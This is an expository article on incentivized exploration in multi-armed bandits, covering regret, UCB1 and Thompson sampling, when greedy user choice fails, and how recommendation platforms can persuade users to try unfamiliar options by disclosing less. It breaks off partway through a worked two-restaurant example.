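# Incentives in bandit exploration: what regret analysis leaves out, and what follows for recommender systems

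## Bandits, regret and who bears the cost of exploring

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options of unknown quality and learns how good an option is only by trying it. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Each choice yields both a reward and information, but seeking one conflicts with seeking the other. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on current information; exploration means choosing an option to learn about it. The theory dates from 1933, when Thompson proposed a method for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements, headlines and search results.

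Recommender systems also use bandit algorithms, but the gambler's role is split between the platform and its users. The platform suggests a film, a restaurant or a route, a user decides whether to take the suggestion, and the result helps the platform advise later users. Incentivized exploration is the problem of getting self-interested users to try uncertain options for the benefit of later users.

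### The protocol and the score

A diner has T = 1,000 evenings and two restaurants, A and B, to choose from. In each round (an evening), the diner picks one arm (a restaurant) and receives a reward of 1 for a good meal or 0 for a bad one. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic model, which makes three assumptions. The learner, here the diner, sees only the chosen arm's reward, so an evening at A reveals nothing about what B would have served. Each arm's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same whatever the learner does. Rewards lie in a fixed range, here from 0 to 1.

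Regret scores the learner against someone who knew the best arm from the start:

R(T) = T · μ* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here μ* is the mean reward of the best arm, r_t is the reward in round t, and E is the expected value. Suppose A serves a good meal with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8. Over 1,000 evenings, a diner who always eats at A can expect 600 good meals, while one who always eats at B can expect 800, so the regret of staying with A is 200. This regret is linear because the expected loss stays at 0.2 per evening. If regret is sublinear, the average loss per round, R(T)/T, tends to zero as T grows.

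Instantaneous regret is the expected loss in a single round, while Bayesian regret averages R(T) over a prior distribution of how good the arms are. Suppose the diner knows that A's rate is 0.6 and thinks B's is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Always eating at A loses 200 good meals in the first case and none in the second, so its Bayesian regret is 100. Suppose instead that the diner spends the first 20 evenings at B, which is almost always enough to tell 0.8 from 0.2, and then settles on the better restaurant. The regret is then zero if B is good and 20 × 0.4 = 8 if B is bad, so the Bayesian regret is about 4.

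All of these measures assume that the restaurants do not change. If a restaurant changes its cooking in response to diners' choices, the fixed benchmark T · μ* is no longer meaningful, and theorists use policy regret instead.

### How algorithms explore

The diner's plan of 20 evenings at B is a schedule fixed in advance. Slivkins shows that the best schedule of this kind has worst-case regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Algorithms do better when they adjust how much they explore based on the results so far, which requires a measure of how uncertain each estimate still is.

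Confidence bounds measure how far an arm's average reward may be from its true mean. After n trials with average reward m, the interval runs from m − r to m + r, where the confidence radius r equals √(2 ln T / n). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sample average, the interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the radius, so with T = 1,000 it falls from about 0.37 after 100 trials to about 0.19 after 400.

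The algorithm UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest upper end, m + r. If A has averaged 0.60 over 400 meals and B 0.50 over 100, the upper ends are 0.79 and 0.87, and UCB1 picks B despite its lower average. A high upper end can come from good results or from few trials, and either is a reason to try the arm. As long as each interval contains its arm's true mean, the upper end of the chosen arm is at least that of the best arm, which is at least μ*. The chosen arm's upper end also exceeds its own mean by at most 2r, so the arm's gap Δ, the distance between its mean and μ*, is at most 2r. Rearranging gives n ≤ 8 ln T / Δ², which limits how often the algorithm can choose a bad arm.

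Thompson sampling uses beliefs about each arm's success rate instead of confidence intervals. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains it for outcomes that are either a success or a failure. The belief about each arm starts as a uniform distribution, written Beta(1, 1). Every success adds one to the first number and every failure adds one to the second. In each round the algorithm draws a possible success rate for each arm from these distributions and picks the arm with the highest draw. It therefore picks each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the data so far. In the tutorial's example, one arm has 600 successes in 1,000 trials, another has 400 in 1,000, and a third has 2 in 5. Greedy choice, which always takes the arm with the highest current estimate, would stay with the first arm. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities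 of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never tries the second arm, which a thousand trials have all but ruled out, but it keeps trying the third because five trials are too few to rule it out. Russo and colleagues name Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that have used Thompson sampling.

Both algorithms achieve the now-standard regret rates. In the worst case over all problem instances, regret with K arms grows roughly as √(KT), or about √T when there are few arms. For a fixed instance, it grows as log T divided by the gap, summed over the inferior arms. These rates are consistent because a tiny gap makes the better arm hard to identify but also means that each mistake adds little regret. Regret is largest when the gaps are about 1/√T. Neither rate can be improved much. For every algorithm and every T, regret is at least of order √(KT) on some instance,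 and any algorithm that does tolerably well on all instances has at least logarithmic regret on each instance with an inferior arm.

These guarantees describe how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Ignoring constants, a regret of √T means an average loss of about 0.03 per round after a thousand rounds and 0.001 after a million. The constants matter over short horizons. In the restaurant example, where the gap Δ is 0.2, the UCB1 argument bounds regret by 8 ln T / Δ, which is about 276 when T is 1,000. That bound is higher than the 200 lost by never trying B. At a million rounds, the bound is about 553, while never trying B loses 200,000.

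### One learner or several parties

The formula for R(T) adds up the rewards of all rounds as if one person received them. This is true of the lone diner, who chooses the restaurant, eats the bad meals and enjoys the better evenings later. Russo and colleagues give the similar case of a commuter looking for the fastest way to work, who loses time on a slow morning by experimenting and gets it back on later mornings. Such a learner has good reason to explore. In the example, the diner gives up 2 good meals in expectation by spending 20 evenings at B, because B's expected rate is 0.5 against A's 0.6. In return, the diner has an even chance of 0.2 extra good meals on each of the remaining 980 evenings, an expected gain of 98 good meals.

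If 1,000 different people eat out once each and make the same choices as the single diner, regret does not change, because the formula contains the same thousand rewards. But each of the first 20 diners gives up a tenth of a good meal in expectation, and the expected gain of 98 good meals goes to other people. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) describes this conflict as one in which each person wants to exploit and would rather that earlier people had explored.

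| Part of the learner's role | Lone learner | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the arm | The learner | The platform recommends; the present user decides |
| Bearing the cost of a bad trial | The learner | The present user |
| Seeing the outcome | The learner | The present user and the platform |
| Gaining from what the trial taught | The learner | Later users, and the platform if better advice brings it business |
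| Supplying the arm | Nobody; the arm is fixed | Creators, who may change it |

Incentives are hardly an issue when there is only one learner, because whoever bears any loss from a trial also benefits from it. Splitting these roles, as in the table, raises several questions that need separate answers. A user may have no reason to accept a recommendation that is partly an experiment. Later users would benefit from the experiment but have no say in it, so their interests count only if the platform takes them into account.

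Whether the platform does so depends on its business. In his textbook, Slivkins assumes that the platform aims to maximize its users' total welfare, and he thinks a commercial platform's goals would typically be close to that. In the same chapter he allows for exceptions, such as a vendor that prefers to sell expensive products or a hospital that wants its free trial to favour cheap treatments. Creators pose a different problem, because a restaurant owner who responds to the algorithm breaks the assumption that an arm's rewards follow a fixed distribution.

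### Beliefs, commitment and the incentive condition

Most of the theory concerns the present user and usually assumes that this user is myopic, picking whatever looks best now and giving no weight to what later users could learn. Foresight would not help much, because even people who look ahead prefer to leave exploring to others, as Slivkins (2021) observes in *Exploration and Persuasion*. If the platform simply publishes all past results, each myopic user makes the greedy choice, and the better arm may never be tried.

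Which arm looks best depends on a user's beliefs, starting with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the arms' mean rewards held before any data come in. The thousand diners' prior puts A at 0.6 and B at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chances, so a myopic diner with no other information picks A. The standard model assumes that the platform and all users share the same prior, and that this prior is correct, meaning the true means are drawn from it. Slivkins's textbook describes both assumptions as idealized, though very common in theoretical economics.

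The platform can influence users without paying them because it has seen the outcomes of past choices and a single user has not. This information asymmetry gives users a reason to listen, since a recommendation of B may mean that earlier diners liked it. To judge how likely that is, a user has to know how the platform chooses its recommendations. A diner who suspects that the platform sends everybody to B regardless of the results learns nothing from being sent there. The theory therefore assumes commitment, which means that the platform can fix a recommendation policy in advance and users will believe that it follows the policy.

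A policy is Bayesian incentive compatible, or BIC, if following it maximizes each user's expected reward, given that user's beliefs. In symbols, where rec_t is the recommendation in round t and μ(a) is the mean reward of arm a:

E[ μ(a) − μ(a′) | rec_t = a, and all earlier users followed their recommendations ] ≥ 0

The inequality must hold in every round, for every arm a that the policy might recommend and every alternative a′. This means that a user who is told "take a", and who knows the policy but not the history, must expect a to be at least as good as any other option. A policy of always recommending B fails because the recommendation gives the user no information, so the expected difference stays at 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. A policy that recommends B only once the platform knows it to be a 0.8 restaurant passes with a margin of 0.2, but people must already have eaten at B for the platform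 to know this. A BIC policy that also explores must mix recommendations of arms known to be good with experimental ones, so that the expected gain from the first at least offsets the expected loss from the second.

The definition assumes that each user knows the round in which they arrive, which is rarely realistic. Sellke and Slivkins (2020) point out in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* that the condition extends easily to users who have only beliefs about their arrival time. They also note that if everyone follows recommendations, the problem reduces to the ordinary bandit problem. A BIC policy is therefore a bandit algorithm with one additional constraint, and we can still use regret to measure its performance. The price of incentives is the performance lost to that constraint.

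*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) and *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) opened the study of this problem. According to *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016), the first treats two actions with one user per round, while the second models a continuous flow of information to a continuum of users.

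Standard regret analysis omits incentives, but a specialist literature has studied them in bandit problems for over a decade. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) lists variants with payments, social networks, discounting of the future and fairness requirements, and cites older work on long-lived agents who explore with no platform to coordinate them. *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) reports that all published work on incentivized exploration had until then focused on small, unstructured sets of options, mainly with independent beliefs about each option. A real catalogue is large, and what a user believes about one film usually affects what they believe about similar films.

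## Deciding whether users will explore enough on their own

A platform that publishes every past result and lets people choose for themselves needs no recommendation policy. This is good enough if users explore anyway, whether because results from their favourite option disappoint them, their tastes differ, or they want to learn for their own later choices. It makes sense to check this before designing incentives, since incentives have drawbacks and some systems do not need them.

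### Full disclosure and greedy choice

If every diner sees all earlier choices and how the meals turned out, each makes the greedy choice based on that record. As Slivkins points out, the diners together then carry out the greedy algorithm, so its regret measures how well they do as a group.

In the running example they do badly: A's rate is already known, so meals there teach nobody anything and nobody ever tries B.

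Diners may do better if A's quality is also uncertain, because bad results at A can lead them to try B. In this example, each restaurant serves the same quality every night, on a scale from 0 to 1. Diners think A's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and B's anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior means are again 0.6 and 0.5. The first diner goes to A and reports its quality. If it is below 0.5, the second diner tries B, and from then on everyone knows which restaurant is better. If it is above 0.5, which happens with probability 62.5%, nobody ever tries B. Averaged over the prior, diners lose about 0.026 each, or 26 over a thousand diners.

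### A proof that greedy choice can miss the better arm

When rewards are random, beliefs move up and down, so the outcome is no longer obvious. But a short proof shows that if users share a correct prior and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that greedy choice never tries the second arm is at least the difference between the two arms' prior means. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) credits the proof to Mark Sellke.

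Let H_t be the record that diner t sees, and let Z_t = E[μ_A − μ_B | H_t] be A's expected advantage given that record.

1. Diner t chooses B only if Z_t ≤ 0. At the start, Z₁ = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
2. Z_t is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. A new meal can move the estimate either way, but a Bayesian who expected it to rise would already have raised it.
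3. Let τ be the first round in which a diner chooses B, or T + 1 if nobody does. The record up to any round is enough to tell whether τ has arrived, and τ is never later than T + 1. For a stopping time of this kind, the optional stopping theorem states that the martingale's expected value on stopping equals its starting value. So E[Z_τ] = 0.1.
4. Split this expectation into two cases:

0.1 = P(B tried) · E[Z_τ | B tried] + P(B never tried) · E[Z_τ | B never tried]

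The first product is at most zero, because a diner tries B only when Z ≤ 0. The expected advantage in the second product is at most 1. Therefore, P(B never tried) ≥ 0.1.

The number of diners, T, does not appear in the result, so waiting for more users does not help. The 10% is only a minimum, and the true figure in the fixed-quality example was 62.5%. The minimum is low partly because it allows A's expected advantage to be as large as 1. With independent priors, B's expected quality stays at 0.5 until someone tries it, so the advantage cannot exceed 0.5 and the same equation gives a minimum of 20%.

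Never trying B costs nothing if A is better, so it takes another step to show that regret is linear. Slivkins assumes independent priors and picks a small number α such that A's quality is 1 − 2α or more with probability at most half the difference in prior means, here 0.05. With probability at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, diners then never try B and A's quality is below 1 − 2α. B's own quality has no influence on this event, because nobody has been there. If B's quality also exceeds 1 − α, every diner loses at least α. Multiplying these together gives

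Bayesian regret ≥ T · α · 0.05 · P(μ_B > 1 − α)

which is linear in T whenever B has some chance of being nearly perfect. The bound is very loose. In the fixed-quality example we can take α = 0.02, and the guaranteed loss is 0.00002 per diner, over a thousand times less than the actual 0.026. A designer can rely on it for how the loss grows, but not for how large it is.

### Optimists, pessimists and everyone in between

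Few people compute Bayesian posteriors before choosing a restaurant, so Banihashem and colleagues allow a wide range of cruder behaviour. Each user sees the full history, including N₀ initial reviews of each of two arms, and gives each arm a score. If an arm has n reviews with average m, its score may be any number between m − √(η/n) and m + √(η/n), so the parameter η limits how far the score can be from the average. The user picks the arm with the higher score. Unbiased users score each arm at its average and so choose greedily, while optimists use the upper end of the interval and pessimists the lower end. Users may differ from one another, choose partly at random or give more weight to recent reviews.

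UCB1 also fits this description, with η = 2 ln T, which is about 14 for a thousand rounds and 28 for a million. The algorithm therefore becomes more optimistic as the number of rounds grows. People have no reason to do the same, so the paper treats η as fixed.

With η fixed, the probability that no user ever picks the better arm is at least e^(−O(η)), where O(η) stands for η times an unspecified constant. This learning failure makes regret linear. The proof considers the case where the better arm's initial reviews average below some threshold and, independently, the worse arm's average never falls below a slightly higher one. If the thresholds are more than 2√(η/N₀) apart, users choose the worse arm even if they judge it as harshly as the model allows and the better arm as generously. Nobody then picks the better arm, so its low average never changes.

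For unbiased users, the paper shows that if the gap between the arms is smaller than about 1/√N₀, where N₀ is the number of initial reviews per arm, the failure probability is at least of order 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the reviews therefore only halves this lower bound. The older argument for failure relied on every initial review of the better arm being bad. With 100 reviews of an arm that succeeds half the time, the probability of this is about 10⁻³⁰, whereas the new bound is of order one in ten. Initial reviews help much more when the gap is large, because they are then enough to identify the better arm.

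Pessimism does not help, because with enough initial reviews the minimum failure probability is about the same for pessimistic users as for unbiased ones. This holds however pessimistic users are and however much their pessimism varies. It matters in practice because risk-averse people behave like pessimists.

Optimists do help, even in small numbers. If a share q of users are optimists, regret is at most of order

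T · e^(−Ω(η)) + η/(qΔ)

for a given gap Δ between the arms, where Ω(η) is again η times an unspecified constant. The optimists keep trying the better arm until its average is accurate, after which even pessimists choose it. With 2% optimists instead of 100%, the second term is 50 times larger, but it does not grow with the number of users. The first term does grow, at a rate that depends on how optimistic the optimists are, and it disappears only if their η rises with log T. A few moderate optimists therefore prevent most failures but not all. Banihashem and colleagues do not assume that optimists are typical, though they cite evidence that optimism is a common bias.

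The failures also appear in the paper's simulations of two arms, which used success rates of 0.5 ± 0.05 in one setting and 0.5 ± 0.01 in another, with a thousand runs of each. Failures were substantial but became rarer as optimism increased. Having more arms can make failures more likely. If one arm is best and many others are nearly as good, any of the others may have a lucky run that keeps users away from the best.

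### Users who make several choices

The results so far assume that each user chooses once. But someone who plans to eat out five times on holiday has a selfish reason to try an unknown restaurant on the first evening. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) ask whether users who explore for their own benefit together explore enough for everyone.

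In their model, each user makes an episode of m choices in a row and then leaves. There are two arms with success-or-failure rewards. All users share independent Beta priors over the arms' success rates and see the full history. Each user follows the plan that maximizes their own expected utility over the episode. Utility can be any non-constant function of the rewards that ignores their order and never falls when a reward rises, such as their sum, maximum or minimum. Users may skip a round for a reward of zero. Choosing either arm has a small selection cost, which represents time and effort and stops users from exploring when they have nothing to gain.

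Users still typically fail to learn which arm is better. For every fixed m and every prior that initially favors one arm, there is a positive probability that the other arm is better by a clear margin but users try it only a few times. Bayesian regret is linear if the selection cost is small enough.

Private exploration may never start, or may stop too soon. Suppose that A's rate is known to be 0.6, that diners start with a uniform belief about B, and that each wants as many good meals as possible. For a diner with three evenings, the best plan that starts at B yields 1.78 good meals in expectation, against 1.8 for staying at A, so nobody tries B. With ten evenings each, the first diner does start at B. If that meal is bad, B's expected rate falls to 1/3, and another visit would yield 0.27 fewer good meals in expectation than a visit to A. Even if that visit revealed B's rate exactly, a diner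 with ten evenings left could expect to gain only 0.19 good meals over the other nine by using that information. The first diner and all later ones therefore stay at A. If B's true rate is 0.8, there is a 20% chance that the first meal there is bad and everyone then stays at A, even though B is better.

The paper's lower bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially in m, but how the actual probability changes with m is an open question. The analysis is intended for short episodes, such as a shopper trying a few products or someone trying several prompts on an AI system and keeping the best result. The paper suggests treating a person who comes back later as a new user, because people may plan within one burst of activity but not across bursts. Someone who planned over an unlimited future would eventually find the best arm on their own.

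Users learn successfully in some versions of the model. In one, only a user's best result counts, users cannot skip, and they break ties at random. A user who succeeds on the first try then has nothing left to gain or lose and may pick either arm afterwards. This exploration disappears if each selection carries even a small penalty and users can stop.

### When differences in taste do the exploring

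All the diners so far have had the same tastes. If tastes differ, an arm that looks poor to most people may look best to a few, so their choices produce information about it. Theorists study this with contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a description of the user or the options, called the context, before each choice. In the linear version, the context is a list of numbers, and an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights.

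Suppose every diner has a taste for spice, x, between −1 and 1. Restaurant A is worth 0.6 to everyone, while B is worth 0.5 + 0.3x, so B is better for diners with x above 1/3. Early reviews of B happened to be low, and its current estimate is 0.4 + 0.3x. Diners with x above 2/3 still go to B, and their reviews correct the estimate. Because the estimate is linear in x, the correction also applies to diners with milder tastes, some of whom then start going to B. The estimate is corrected without anyone choosing a restaurant they expect to like less.

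Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that greedy choice achieves the best possible growth rate of regret with two arms, linear rewards and a condition they call covariate diversity. For a context vector X and every direction u, the condition requires that

λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀ > 0

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. λ_min is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is positive only if the contexts vary in every direction. With two arms, greedy choice divides users along a line (or a plane, with more features), and each arm gets the users on one side. The condition guarantees that both arms get a varied group of users wherever the current estimates place that line.

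The restaurant example does not meet the condition. If early reviews had lowered the estimate for B to 0.2 + 0.3x, even the person who liked spice most would have expected only 0.5 there, and nobody would have gone. The condition fails because of the constant term, the part of B's quality that is the same for everyone. This term acts as a feature with the value 1 for every user, so a direction with negative weight on that feature and zero weight on the others has no users on its positive side. Differences in taste therefore protect an item much less when its quality is largely common to all users. Bastani and colleagues show only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability when covariate diversity is absent or there are more than two arms.

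Greedy choice can also work under weaker assumptions about the contexts. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the contexts, then add random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. If all arms share one set of d weights, greedy choice needs no initial data and its regret is of order √(Td)/σ², up to logarithmic factors. If each arm has its own weights, greedy choice needs a warm start, though the number of initial samples required does not depend on T. With too few initial samples, regret can be linear in T with constant probability.

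*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) compares greedy choice with every other algorithm on the same problem. When contexts are diverse in a similar sense, greedy choice matches the best possible Bayesian regret up to factors that are powers of log T, so exploring on purpose gains very little.

Greedy choice also has empirical support. Bastani and colleagues report that Bietti and co-authors ran contextual bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets in 2018, and that greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of them. These algorithms pool all the data and fit a model, whereas users who read reviews don't statistically adjust for the reviewers' characteristics. A platform can therefore rely on this result only if it does the modelling and users accept its personal predictions.

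### Very large catalogues

Greedy choice can also succeed when there are many good arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least √T arms over T rounds, or at least 1,000 arms for a million rounds. It assumes that the share of arms within ε of a perfect reward is proportional to ε, so a large catalogue contains many nearly perfect arms.

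Their greedy algorithm tries every arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average. A mediocre arm with a lucky start loses its lead as its average falls towards its true mean. With success-or-failure rewards, a nearly perfect arm has a reasonable chance of keeping its average above a high threshold throughout. The algorithm needs only one such arm to do so, and the probability that none does falls exponentially with the number of nearly perfect arms. With k arms, regret is of order max(k, T/k), up to logarithmic factors. If the algorithm tries only a random sample of √T arms, regret is therefore about √T, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. For more general rewards the proven bound is weaker, of order max(k, T/√k), but in the simulations greedy choice on a random sample of arms beat every alternative, including UCB and Thompson sampling. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*,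 by Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), gives near-optimal worst-case bounds for similar methods, including on problems with infinitely many arms.

*"Greedy" Is Good* (Krakovsky, 2021) illustrates the advice for companies that run online experiments: try 100 randomly chosen options instead of all 10,000, then stay with whatever has done best. A company can do this if it assigns options to visitors, but myopic users who choose for themselves may not try each of the 100 options even once.

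Suppose that a city has hundreds of restaurants. Each has a fixed quality, which diners believe is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An untried restaurant has an expected quality of 0.5, so diners move on from any place below 0.5 and keep returning to the first one above it. The restaurant they settle on has an average quality of 0.75, while the best is close to 1. Diners therefore lose about 0.25 each, and adding more restaurants doesn't reduce that loss. If each restaurant had received a single visit at the start, everyone would now be eating at the best one. A large catalogue reduces the exploration that a platform has to arrange but does not eliminate the need for it.

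### Where the line runs

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives one criterion that covers these results. In the problems it considers, the learner knows a finite list of possible worlds, one of which is true, and each world specifies a mean reward for every arm. The greedy algorithm picks the world that best fits the data so far and takes the best arm in that world.

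A decoy is a false world in which a truly suboptimal arm is best and has the same mean reward as in reality. In the running example, if B's true rate is 0.8, the world in which B's rate is 0.2 is a decoy. A is the best choice in the decoy world and serves good meals at a rate of 0.6 in both worlds, so diners can't tell the two apart by eating at A, however many meals they have there. If diners also know that the two rates add up to 1.4, they can infer from A's rate of 0.6 that B's is 0.8, which rules out the decoy.

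Without a decoy, greedy choice has regret of order log T for any initial data. With a decoy and one initial sample per arm, greedy choice has a positive probability of settling permanently on the decoy's best arm, so its regret is linear in T. That probability can be very small. Its lower bound falls exponentially with the number of arms and with the inverse square of the smallest difference between possible rewards.

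Slivkins and colleagues then check standard models for decoys:

| Model | Greedy choice |
|---|---|
| Linear rewards, no contexts | Fails on almost all instances |
| Similar arms have similar rewards (Lipschitz), no contexts | Fails on almost all instances |
| Polynomial rewards, no contexts | Fails on almost all well-behaved instances |
| Linear rewards, diverse contexts | Succeeds |
| Linear rewards, contexts that leave out some directions | May fail |
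| Similar users and arms have similar rewards, with contexts | Fails on almost all instances |

The last row shows that user diversity replaces exploration only when the model carries information from one group of users to a very different one. In a linear model, spice lovers' reports determine the weights that apply to everyone. If we know only that similar people have similar tastes, their reports tell us little about people unlike them, and those people can remain stuck. According to the paper, almost any sensible algorithm succeeds without decoys, because data on an inferior arm are then enough to show that it is inferior.

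### A checklist for a real system

The first question is who makes the final choice. If users pick from a menu, the results on myopic choice apply directly. In an autoplay feed, the platform chooses the next item and users can only skip or leave, so the platform can run an ordinary bandit algorithm as long as its experiments don't drive people away. It should still check its own ranking system, because a system that always plays the item with the highest predicted rating is greedy even when users don't choose the items.

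The next factor is how much of the past users see. Learning can fail even if they don't read every review, because an average and a count for each option carry enough information in the models above. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins note that theorists do not yet understand what happens when users see only part of the history, even when each user makes only one choice. A later section covers withholding history on purpose as a remedy.

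A test of user diversity should check whether every option looks best to somebody, and whether it still would after a run of bad reviews. Counting age groups or countries is not enough. The test should also check whether the prediction model can use one group's experience to improve recommendations for another, and how well it predicts for groups whose data it has not seen. If item quality is mostly the same for all users, or if the model predicts badly outside the groups it was trained on, diversity is a weak reason to skip exploration.

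Returning users' incentive to explore depends on how many choices they plan together. If a user makes ten purchases a year without considering future purchases, each is a separate episode of length one. Longer episodes give users more reason to explore, particularly when trying something takes little money or effort and a bad result does no lasting harm.

The logs come last, and they need careful reading. Heavy concentration on a few popular items proves nothing, because users who have found the best option and users stuck on a decoy produce the same data about their favourite. The evidence lies in the options that they neglect:

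- An option has stopped receiving trials although its confidence interval still extends above the leader's average. With 12 ratings and a success rate of 0.5, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.78, so such an option may well be better than a leader at 0.6.
- Early luck has lasting effects. Among items that looked alike at launch, those with a few bad first ratings never receive many more.
- Neglected items beat their recorded averages when a favourite sells out and people have to choose something else. Users abandon items after bad runs, so the averages at which those items stop tend to be too low.
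- Hardly any choices go to items with few reviews, which suggests that the population has few optimists.
- The users who choose an item are too alike for the model to learn how others would rate it.

Bastani and colleagues base an algorithm, Greedy-First, on the last of these signs. It starts by choosing greedily and tests, from the observed contexts and rewards, whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If an arm's data are not varied enough, the algorithm switches to a standard method that explores. The manager can also decide at that point to drop the arm instead of exploring it. The test doesn't require knowing in advance whether users are diverse enough, and when they are, the algorithm very probably never explores.

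A platform can see from an item's count of zero trials that exploration is missing. But the item has no ratings, so the platform can't tell what its users have lost as a result until some of them try it.

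## Recommending unfamiliar options by revealing less than the platform knows

When users neglect an option worth trying, a platform can often change their choices by telling them less instead of paying them. If diners read that last night's meal at restaurant A was good, they will go to A. If the platform tells them only to "go to B", they have to consider that the meal at A may have been bad. If that is likely enough, they will go to B, even though the platform may only want to find out what B is like.

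### One recommendation to one diner

Suppose again that each restaurant serves the same quality every night. A's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. B's quality is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, independently of A's. The prior means are 0.5 and 0.4, so diner 1 goes to A. This example comes from *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026).

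Under full disclosure, diner 2 reads diner 1's report and, as in the earlier fixed-quality example, tries B only if A disappointed diner 1. If A's quality is above 0.4, which happens with probability 0.6, nobody ever tries B. The resulting loss averages 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072 per diner, where 0.4 is the chance that B is good and 0.18 is the integral of 1 − x over A's quality x from 0.4 to 1.

Now suppose the platform keeps the report to itself. It recommends B to diner 2 if A's quality is at most 0.8, and A otherwise. If diner 2 knows this rule and hears "B", they can infer only that A's quality lies between 0 and 0.8. A's average quality over that range is 0.4, the same as B's, so diner 2 has no reason to refuse. The probability that diner 2 tries B rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

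Diners follow the recommendation because it covers two kinds of case without revealing which one applies. B is the better bet when A's quality is below 0.4, but the worse bet when A's quality is between 0.4 and 0.8, and a diner who knew it was in that higher range would refuse. The diner's gain in the low cases offsets the loss in the higher ones.

No message can persuade diner 2 to choose B more often than this, because A's quality must average at most 0.4 across the cases where diner 2 chooses B, and the range from 0 to 0.8 is the most probable set of cases with that average. With a cutoff of 0.9, the average would be 0.45, and diner 2 would ignore every recommendation of B, including the good ones.

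Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion. One party has information, announces a rule for what it will reveal, and uses the rule to influence another party's choice. Slivkins solves the case in which A's quality has only two possible values, v_L and v_H, with B's prior mean between them. If μ_A⁰ and μ_B⁰ are the prior means, the highest probability with which the platform can get a diner to B is

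(v_H − μ_A⁰) / (v_H − μ_B⁰)

Suppose A's quality is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chances and B's mean is 0.4. The platform can then get users to choose B with probability 0.3/0.4 = 75%, compared with 50% under full disclosure, by recommending B whenever A's quality is 0.2 and half the time when it is 0.8.

### Why a recommendation is enough

More elaborate messages, such as star ratings or a selection of reviews, would not help the platform in this model. The platform knows the diner's beliefs, so it can work out which restaurant the diner would choose after each possible message and send only that restaurant's name. A diner who hears "B" knows that the original message would have been one of those that make B look at least as good as A. B's expected advantage given the recommendation is an average of its expected advantages after those messages, and since none of them is negative, the average isn't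 either. The diner therefore makes the same choice as after the original message, and the platform learns just as much from it.

This argument, a version of the revelation principle, reduces the search for a good messaging policy to the search for a good BIC recommendation policy. With two options, the platform only needs to check that diners are willing to follow recommendations of B. B's expected advantage over A is negative before any recommendation, so if it is zero or more after "B", it must be negative after "A", and diners will be willing to follow that recommendation too.

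The principle depends on strong assumptions. It fails if diners have private information about past meals, because the platform then can't predict how they will respond. It also assumes that people make the inference correctly, which experiments would have to test. Slivkins notes that people may dislike being singled out for exploration, or refuse to follow a recommendation without supporting evidence.

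The platform's ability to commit to a recommendation rule also matters. With a thousand diners to come, a platform that cares about their total welfare would like to send diner 2 to B even when A's quality is 0.9. If diner 2 suspects the platform of doing this, a recommendation of B no longer indicates that A's quality is below 0.8.

### The optimal scheme for two options

The rule for diner 2 leaves B untried when A's quality is above 0.8. The platform can send later diners to B in those cases, because as far as they know, it may already have learned that B is good. The working-paper version of *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2013) derived the optimal policy for two options with fixed but unknown payoffs. One of its motivating examples is the navigation service Waze, whose president and cofounder had acknowledged that it sometimes recommends a route because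 it lacks information about that route.

In the example, their scheme works as follows:

1. The platform recommends A to diner 1 and learns A's quality.
2. It recommends B to diner 2 if A's quality is at most 0.8, and A otherwise.
3. If diner 2 tried B, the platform now knows both qualities and recommends the better restaurant to diner 3. If diner 2 went to A, it recommends B to diner 3.
4. It recommends the better restaurant to everyone else.

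Diner 3 hears "B" in two situations. In one, A's quality is at most 0.8 and diner 2 has found B to be excellent. This contributes an expected gain of

0.4 × ∫ (1 − x) dx, from 0 to 0.8 = 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192

In the other situation, A's quality is above 0.8 and nobody has tried B. This contributes an expected loss of

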